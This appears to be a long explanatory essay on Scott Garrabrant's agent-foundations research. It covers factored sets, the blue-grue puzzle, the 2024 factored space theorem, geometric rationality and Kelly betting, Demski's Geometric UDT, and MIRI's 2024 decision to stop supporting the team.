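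Garrabrant's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Each cell's starting state is a factor. The history of a cell's state after one step is a block of 9 starting cells, and after two steps it is a block of 25. If the smaller block lies inside the larger one, the one-step state is before the two-step state, as you would expect.

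These definitions also produce the order Garrabrant wanted between coarse and detailed descriptions. If some factors determine the answer to a detailed question, they also determine the answer to any coarser version of it. The coarse version's history is therefore contained in the detailed version's history, so the coarse version can never come strictly later. The definitions also resolve the puzzle about copies, because two copies of a question have the same history.

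This allows an agent's model to come before its choice, and the choice before the consequences, but it doesn't show that real agents fit the pattern. Filan pointed out that a guess can be wrong, in which case it isn't a coarse version of what happens. Garrabrant agreed and said that a noisy model would not automatically come first, but he replied that high-level descriptions often treat such relationships as exact, as when two calculators do the same sum. That is reasonable for calculators, but most agents' predictions are much less reliable. He put this kind of application in a section of the 2021 paper that he described as speculative.

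The same section does give one definite result about decisions, which is that an agent can safely assume a fact it *observes*. Garrabrant says that an agent observes a fact if its choice can't affect whether the fact holds and, when the fact doesn't hold, its choice affects nothing the agent cares about. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, you see the money but don't observe it in this sense, because your choice affects whether the money is there.

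Factored sets also made it harder for Garrabrant to say what an agent is. Defining agency as time travel makes less sense if time has no loops, and he told Filan that he felt "a little more confused" about the definition than before. He suggested that an agent might be something for which events have several conflicting orders, such as the order inside its plans and the order of physics, but he called this a vague hope.

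### Telling blue from grue

Factored sets turned out to help decide which concepts are basic, a use Garrabrant hadn't been looking for. His example comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose you see many symbols, each a 0 or a 1 and either green or blue. The number is 0 with probability 0.7, and the colour is independently green with probability 0.8. A symbol is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1.

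| Number | Colour | Grue? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | Yes | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 0 | Blue | No | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| 1 | Green | No | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| 1 | Blue | Yes | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

Someone who grew up with the word "grue", which sounds artificial to us, could define "green" as "a grue 0 or a 1 that isn't grue". So you can't tell from the definitions alone which concept is more basic.

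Now suppose this person records only the number and whether the symbol is grue. A 0 is grue with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.2, so the two variables are related, but Pearl's method can't determine which comes first. Garrabrant's method includes every question you can ask about the data, such as "is it a grue 0 or a 1 that isn't grue?" The answer is yes 80% of the time for both 0s and 1s, so the person has discovered a variable that is independent of number, which is colour.

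If that independence reflects how the symbols are produced, the histories of number and colour share no factors. A symbol's colour and whether it is grue together determine its number, so every factor in the history of number must also be in the history of colour or of grue. None is in the history of colour, so all must be in the history of grue. By the same reasoning, the history of grue contains the history of colour. In the simplest model, number and colour are the factors, and the history of grue contains both. Number and colour are therefore both strictly before grue.

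This depends on the independence not being a coincidence. If green and blue were equally likely, a 0 and a 1 would each be grue half the time. Number would then look independent of both grue and colour, and you could not tell from the data whether grue or colour was more basic. Garrabrant acknowledged to Filan that his framework and Pearl's both rule out such coincidences. That is awkward, because people often assign equal probabilities when they have no reason to favour one answer. It also makes it harder to use logical induction to find causes among mathematical statements, because equal probabilities would probably be common there.

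The method also needs a huge number of repeated trials, which people don't have for most situations in life. Garrabrant was more interested in using factored sets to describe situations than in inferring them from data.

### What the 2024 theorem adds

In 2021 Garrabrant proved a theorem that connects histories with probabilities. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are statistically independent given Z in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. An independence that holds only at exactly even odds, as in the case of grue, doesn't count as orthogonality. *Factored Space Models* calls orthogonality "structural independence" and includes a more elegant proof of the theorem by Matthias Mayer.

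Conditioning on Z complicates the definition of a history, because learning something can connect factors that were separate. Two coin tosses are independent, but once you know that they match, you can infer either one from the other. The history of the first toss, given that they match, therefore contains both tosses. In general, the history of X given a particular value of Z is the smallest set of factors that determines X among the remaining possibilities, where learning that value has not connected any factor in the set to one outside it. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value have no factor in common.

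Pearl's causal graphs already had a similar theorem about *d-separation*, a rule for reading from a graph which variables must be independent once you know certain others. The rule finds exactly the independences that hold in every distribution that fits the graph, but it applies only to variables that appear as points in the graph. The 2024 theorem also applies to anything you can calculate from the factors, such as a sum or an average. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space with the same independences and the same order of causes, so the older theorem is a special case of the newer one. Factored spaces can also represent some independences that no causal graph can.

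This is a mathematical advance, and it fixes the specific fault Garrabrant had found in Pearl's graphs. However, the theorem only covers finite sets. Garrabrant had hoped to deal with continuous time eventually, but with infinitely many factors, a question may not have a smallest set of factors that determines its answer.

### Whether it helps with AI

When Filan asked how this work would reduce the risk from AI, Garrabrant said it would mostly do so by making people less confused about agency. He had "opinions in both directions" about whether that was useful. Sometimes he felt that it wouldn't be and that he should do something else. At other times he looked at more practical questions and found that they depended on the things he was already trying to understand.

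Garrabrant's example was Evan Hubinger's work on "myopic" AI systems, which would pursue only short-term results. Filan suggested that ordinary physical time might be enough, since developers could ask for a system that cares about the next ten seconds. Garrabrant answered that nobody could check whether they had got one, because nobody can look at a system and tell what it is optimizing for. This is a good point, but it is more about how to recognize a goal than about what time is. Garrabrant admitted that the thought he had been remembering was about counterfactuals and the boundary of the agent.

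Garrabrant thought the strongest case for factored sets was that they might help people identify the concepts a system uses. Researchers who study a neural network often look at its neurons one by one, but a neuron might correspond to something like grue, a mixture of more basic features. A theory that can find blue in data about grue might help them find those features. Filan objected that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the ones a particular system uses. Garrabrant didn't expect anyone to apply his mathematics directly to a network, and saw it as a proof of concept. He also saw the discovery as a reason to work so abstractly, because he had made it while trying to solve a different problem.

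*Factored Space Models* does not show that either use had worked by December 2024. Garrabrant and his co-authors write that they are interested in applying their ideas to neural networks but don't develop this. Other researchers had already applied a different approach, causal abstraction, to neural networks. It uses a separate causal model for each level of description and then relates the models to one another. *Factored Space Models* suggests only that a theory of causes across levels "may be a useful tool" for working out a system's goals.

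## 2022 to 2026: geometric rationality and the end of MIRI's support

In November 2022, Garrabrant turned from studying time to studying how an agent should choose between uncertain options. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of eight posts, gives that name to a group of techniques that tend to maximize a "geometric expectation", including methods of bargaining, betting and exploring that other people had invented separately. The series began ten days after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. FTX's founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with Garrabrant's own community. Garrabrant had been holding the posts back while he looked for a firmer theory, but he published what he had because people wanted to reorient themselves after the collapse.

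You find an ordinary expectation by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. You find a geometric expectation by raising each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. If you have equal chances of getting $50 and $200, the ordinary expectation is $125 and the geometric expectation is $100, the square root of 50 × 200. Bad outcomes lower the geometric expectation more than the ordinary one, and any chance of ending up with nothing makes it zero.

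Maximizing the geometric expectation always leads to the same choice as maximizing the expected logarithm, and textbooks usually describe these techniques using the logarithm. Garrabrant prefers the geometric expectation because its answer is in dollars, and he doesn't know what a "log dollar" would be.

### Betting on a biased coin

Suppose you have $100 and can bet any part of it, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If you bet a fraction b of your money on heads, your expected wealth is 100 × (1 + 0.2b) dollars, which is highest when you bet everything. The geometric expectation of your wealth is 100 × (1 + b)^0.6 × (1 − b)^0.4 dollars, which is highest when b is 0.2, a bet of $20. Choosing the bet that maximizes the geometric expectation is known as Kelly betting.

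The usual argument for it is about the long run. If you stake everything ten times in a row, your expected wealth is $619, but you have a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. If you stake 20% each time and win six of the ten bets, you finish with about $122.

Garrabrant thinks you have good reason to follow the rule even if you bet only once. He imagines that the version of you who will see heads owns $60 of your money and the version who will see tails owns $40. Each bets its share on the side it will see. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, which leaves $20 on heads. On this view, staking everything on heads means taking money from the version of you who will see tails.

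The rule also gives the same result for a group as for its members. Suppose you have a friend with $100 who thinks the coin has a 90% chance of landing tails. She bets $80 on tails, so the two of you bet a net $60 on tails. A third person with $200 thinks you and your friend are equally likely to be right, so they put the chance of tails at 65% and also bet $60 on tails. If everyone instead staked everything on the side they thought more likely, you and your friend would cancel out, while the third person would bet $200 on tails. Garrabrant wanted a rule that doesn't depend on where you draw the boundary around an agent, and Kelly betting meets that condition in this example.

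### Bargaining and exploring

John Nash's solution to bargaining is to choose the option with the highest product of everyone's gains, compared with what they would get without a deal. Garrabrant interprets this as maximizing the geometric expectation of utility when you don't know which person you will be. Utility is a number for how much someone wants an outcome, but a person's preferences don't determine where zero is or how large the units are. Adding up utilities can therefore give everything to a person with huge units, while doing what is best for whoever has the lowest utility can give everything to a person with tiny units. The units don't matter if you multiply, because doubling one person's numbers doubles every product and doesn't change which option has the highest.

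*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) shows that Nash's solution also reconciles the utilitarian and egalitarian methods. Garrabrant assumes that people can choose at random between options, that everyone can gain from a deal, and that the zero points and each person's weight are already set. You can then choose units of utility so that Nash's solution has both the highest average utility and the highest minimum.

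The proof uses units in which Nash's solution gives everyone exactly 1. If another option had a higher average, giving it a small probability would raise the average slightly. Near 1, a small change in a number is almost equal to the change in its logarithm, so the average logarithm would rise too. That is impossible, because Nash's solution already maximizes the average logarithm. So no option has an average above 1, and therefore none can give everyone more than 1. After Caspar Oesterheld asked whether the proof showed that this solution was unique, Garrabrant corrected his original claim. The solution is unique if everyone has to end up with the same utility, but weaker ideas of fairness can allow others.

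In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022), Garrabrant applies the same idea to an agent that is unsure how the world works. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that turning left is best and a 30% chance that turning right is. Always turning left maximizes its chance of being right, but turning left with probability p = 0.7 maximizes the geometric expectation of that chance, which is p^0.7 × (1 − p)^0.3. Choosing each action with the probability that it is best is called Thompson sampling.

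Thompson sampling lets the agent discover its mistakes. An agent that maximizes expected reward and wrongly believes that wolves will eat it whenever it turns right may never turn right and find out otherwise. Making it try random actions less and less often, for example with probability 1/t on day t, may not fix this. If it thinks the wolves come only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it may never experiment on one of those days. Under Garrabrant's assumptions, which include quick and accurate feedback, the probability that Thompson sampling picks the right action approaches 1.

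Garrabrant uses geometric averages only between people or hypotheses, and ordinary averages within each one. If too much is treated as a single unit, part of it can take everything. With units that are too small, the agent may choose actions in proportion to how good they are instead of really maximizing anything. He thinks the right boundary depends on the context, and he gives no rule for finding it.

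### Alice and Bob

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if your preferences obey a few axioms, you act as though you maximize the expected value of a single utility function. Garrabrant rejects one of these, the independence axiom, which requires that mixing the same third option into two lotteries not change which of them you prefer.

His example is a married couple, whom he treats as one agent. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob wants to live in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then they learn that Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. He would like that much more than either city, while Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, since things will probably turn out very well for Bob.

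Garrabrant gives no figures, but some invented utilities show how multiplying can lead to this plan.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.516 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.470 |

Boston is preferable to Atlanta, but Atlanta is the better fallback when a move to California is likely. A likely move to California with Atlanta as the fallback is even preferable to a certain move to California. An agent with a single utility function never prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes.

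Kelly betting, unlike bargaining, does not conflict with the axiom. When a reader asked about this, Garrabrant agreed that a Kelly bettor can be described as maximizing a utility logarithmic in wealth, which satisfies the usual axioms.

### Whether the couple can be drained of money

The usual objection to giving up independence is that other people could exploit you. Suppose the job falls through, and someone offers to let Alice and Bob switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They prefer Boston when those are the only two options, so it seems they should pay, even though they could have planned from the start to go to Boston for free.

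Garrabrant replies that they would refuse. They are *updateless*, which means they follow the policy they would have chosen in advance, even after learning which possibility is actual. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents this approach as a solution to desires that conflict over time.

Garrabrant uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to challenge some arguments for the independence axiom. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it expected you to pay on tails. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays, but after seeing tails, you gain nothing by paying. Garrabrant concludes that an agent whose preferences are stable when it reflects on them can't always discard possibilities that its evidence has ruled out. Arguments for the independence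 axiom that assume the agent will discard them therefore fail.

This defeats the person with the penny, but it means that Bob has to live in Atlanta because of good luck he didn't have. One commenter suggested keeping the axiom and describing the outcomes in more detail, so that Boston with a job offer and Boston without one have different utilities. That isn't quite enough detail, because with the utilities in the table, the couple would choose Boston as their fallback if Bob's chance of getting the job had been 10% instead of 80%. The description would also have to include how likely the job once seemed, and an axiom that allows such detailed descriptions rules out very little.

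Another commenter cited a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. If a group obeys the standard axioms and respects its members' preferences, it must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. The commenter concluded that multiplying might be a useful procedure for a couple but couldn't represent the couple's preferences. Bob could also compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximize the sum if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, but he had chosen a decision so large that compensation might be impossible. He also asked why Bob could have preferences if the couple couldn't.

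That question matters because Garrabrant wants individuals to treat their own conflicting motives the same way. This is harder to accept than the original example because Alice loses something if the couple always does what Bob wants, but it is less clear that one of your motives can be treated unfairly.

Wei Dai had described a similar case with two AI systems. One wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, and the other wants the same share for staples. They could avoid a war by merging into a single AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities. But the merged AI would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss instead. A reader pointed out that they could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary AI to pursue the winner's goal. In that case, only the agreement has to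 break the axiom, not the AI they build.

### What the theory lacks

*Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation* considers applying the geometric average directly to the utilities of uncertain outcomes. Suppose only 1,000 people are left alive, and you can either take a 51% chance of saving them all or save 500 of them, chosen at random. The gamble gives everyone a better chance of surviving, but its geometric expectation is zero because it might save nobody. The formula also breaks down when some utilities are negative. One attraction of the approach is that it rejects a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second populated Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. The essay concludes that the arithmetic and geometric averages both conflict with some of its author's intuitions.

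Garrabrant's definition avoids the problem with the 1,000 people if each of them counts as a separate party. You then take each person's ordinary chance of survival before multiplying, and 51% for everyone beats 50% for everyone. But the answer then depends on what you count as one party, and he has no rule for drawing that boundary.

At the end of the series, Garrabrant admitted that he had neither the mathematics nor a unified theory, only "a reaction to a flawed theory" and a hint of where a better one might develop. He also wrote that some of the posts were propaganda that didn't draw attention to the flaws, such as the unanswered question of where the zero points come from.

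*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025), by another writer, shows how much this question matters. In a negotiation between two people, zero can be what each would get without a deal. With three or more, some of them might make a deal without the others, so it isn't clear what "without a deal" means. The result can also depend on how people divide themselves into groups. Let B and C be the products that two groups maximize separately, and let b and c be what those products would be if the groups didn't cooperate. If the groups bargain with each other, they maximize (B − b) × (C − c), which can favour a different option from B × C. Garrabrant's betting example had avoided this dependence on grouping, so it is a serious problem for the wider theory. The writer still thought that the couple's choice of Atlanta was wise.

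Demski used bargaining to address a different problem. The LessWrong post *Open-Minded Updatelessness* points out that an updateless agent, in some senses, doesn't learn. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski imagines an AI whose makers think people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. The AI will quickly find out which one people value. If it then makes that one, its expected score is 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

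But people might also care about what the AI would have done if their values had been different. In that case, always making rainbows scores 100, because there is a 50% chance that people value rainbows in both possible worlds. Making whatever people turn out to value still scores 95. An updateless AI would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

Demski proposed a bargain between the two hypotheses. Each is guaranteed at least what it would get from an AI that updates on evidence, and the AI maximizes the product of their gains above that minimum. One reader thought always making rainbows was the right answer in this example. Demski acknowledged that the method fails if two hypotheses favor exactly opposite things, because no plan benefits both and the product is never above zero. He credited discussions with Garrabrant but called the connection to geometric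 rationality "a bit weak", since his version satisfies the standard axioms.

### Whether Garrabrant's reasons had changed

In 2018, Garrabrant presented the risk from AI as the ultimate reason for his work. His posts on geometric rationality are mostly about how the people around him reason. He thought humans naturally spread their bets and try to be fair to their different goals, and that people in his community had persuaded themselves to stop. He blamed utility theory and the belief that the world might soon end, among other things. One of his examples is a person who wants both to save the world and to play a video game.

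AI risk is the background to Garrabrant's argument about desperation. People who expect to fail at saving the world have a reason to gamble, because only unusual luck can help them. Garrabrant answered that if they are right, they will probably lose whatever they do. Their best hope is that they have misjudged the situation, and in that case nobody should want them to take large risks on their own.

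He does not argue that geometric rationality would make AI safer, or say that he had given up on that aim. The posts continue his criticism of the standard concepts of agency. He thought researchers had accepted updateless decision theory without noticing that it removes the need for utility functions. He also mentioned that related work on combining beliefs had slightly changed how he thought about agency. He seems to have changed his subject rather than his motive, but there is little evidence either way.

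He closed by saying that people don't need the mathematics and can "just do the right thing anyway". If this advice is meant for people running their own lives, it is consistent with the precision he had demanded in *Optimization Amplifies*, but it doesn't help someone designing an AI.

### MIRI's decision

In 2023, MIRI began to put policy and communications ahead of research. It thought the whole field of AI alignment was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people.

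In 2024, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had originally sponsored the team. As AI advanced, they increasingly doubted that this type of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. They praised the team for some "stellar work".

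MIRI gave timing as its reason for ending support. It did not say that current concepts of agency were good enough or that better ones would be useless. The decision may still be the most damaging judgement on Garrabrant's case, because it came from people who had supported the work for years. In the comments on the announcement, someone speaking from MIRI's side wrote that its leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that the work was still worth having in the world.

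One commenter was surprised that an organization campaigning for a pause would stop funding research that could use the extra time. MIRI's side replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more. This reply explains why MIRI might prefer other projects, but it also suggests the timing objection would be weaker if MIRI got the pause it wanted.

Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that this kind of research should be ready for a period when AI systems could help with it. If that period comes, researchers may not need to finish a theory by themselves, but they will need to know what to ask for. Garrabrant's own work somewhat supports this. He took about two years to find the right criterion for logical induction and only a day to find the core of the proof, so AI that was good only at finding proofs would have saved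 him little time. Geometric rationality may still be at the earlier stage, since it doesn't yet have a precise statement of what a full theory should achieve.

After talking to the team, the commenter decided not to publish the letter and concluded that the researchers would be better off in an independent home than in an organization that wasn't hopeful about their work. The commenter was helping them look for one, but they had not yet agreed on a leadership structure or a shared agenda.

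*Factored Space Models*, published that December, still mentioned possible uses in AI, so Garrabrant had apparently not abandoned his original purpose. A year later, *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* noted that he had recently written little about geometric rationality on LessWrong, where he had published the series. He is not known to have replied publicly to MIRI's judgement about timing.
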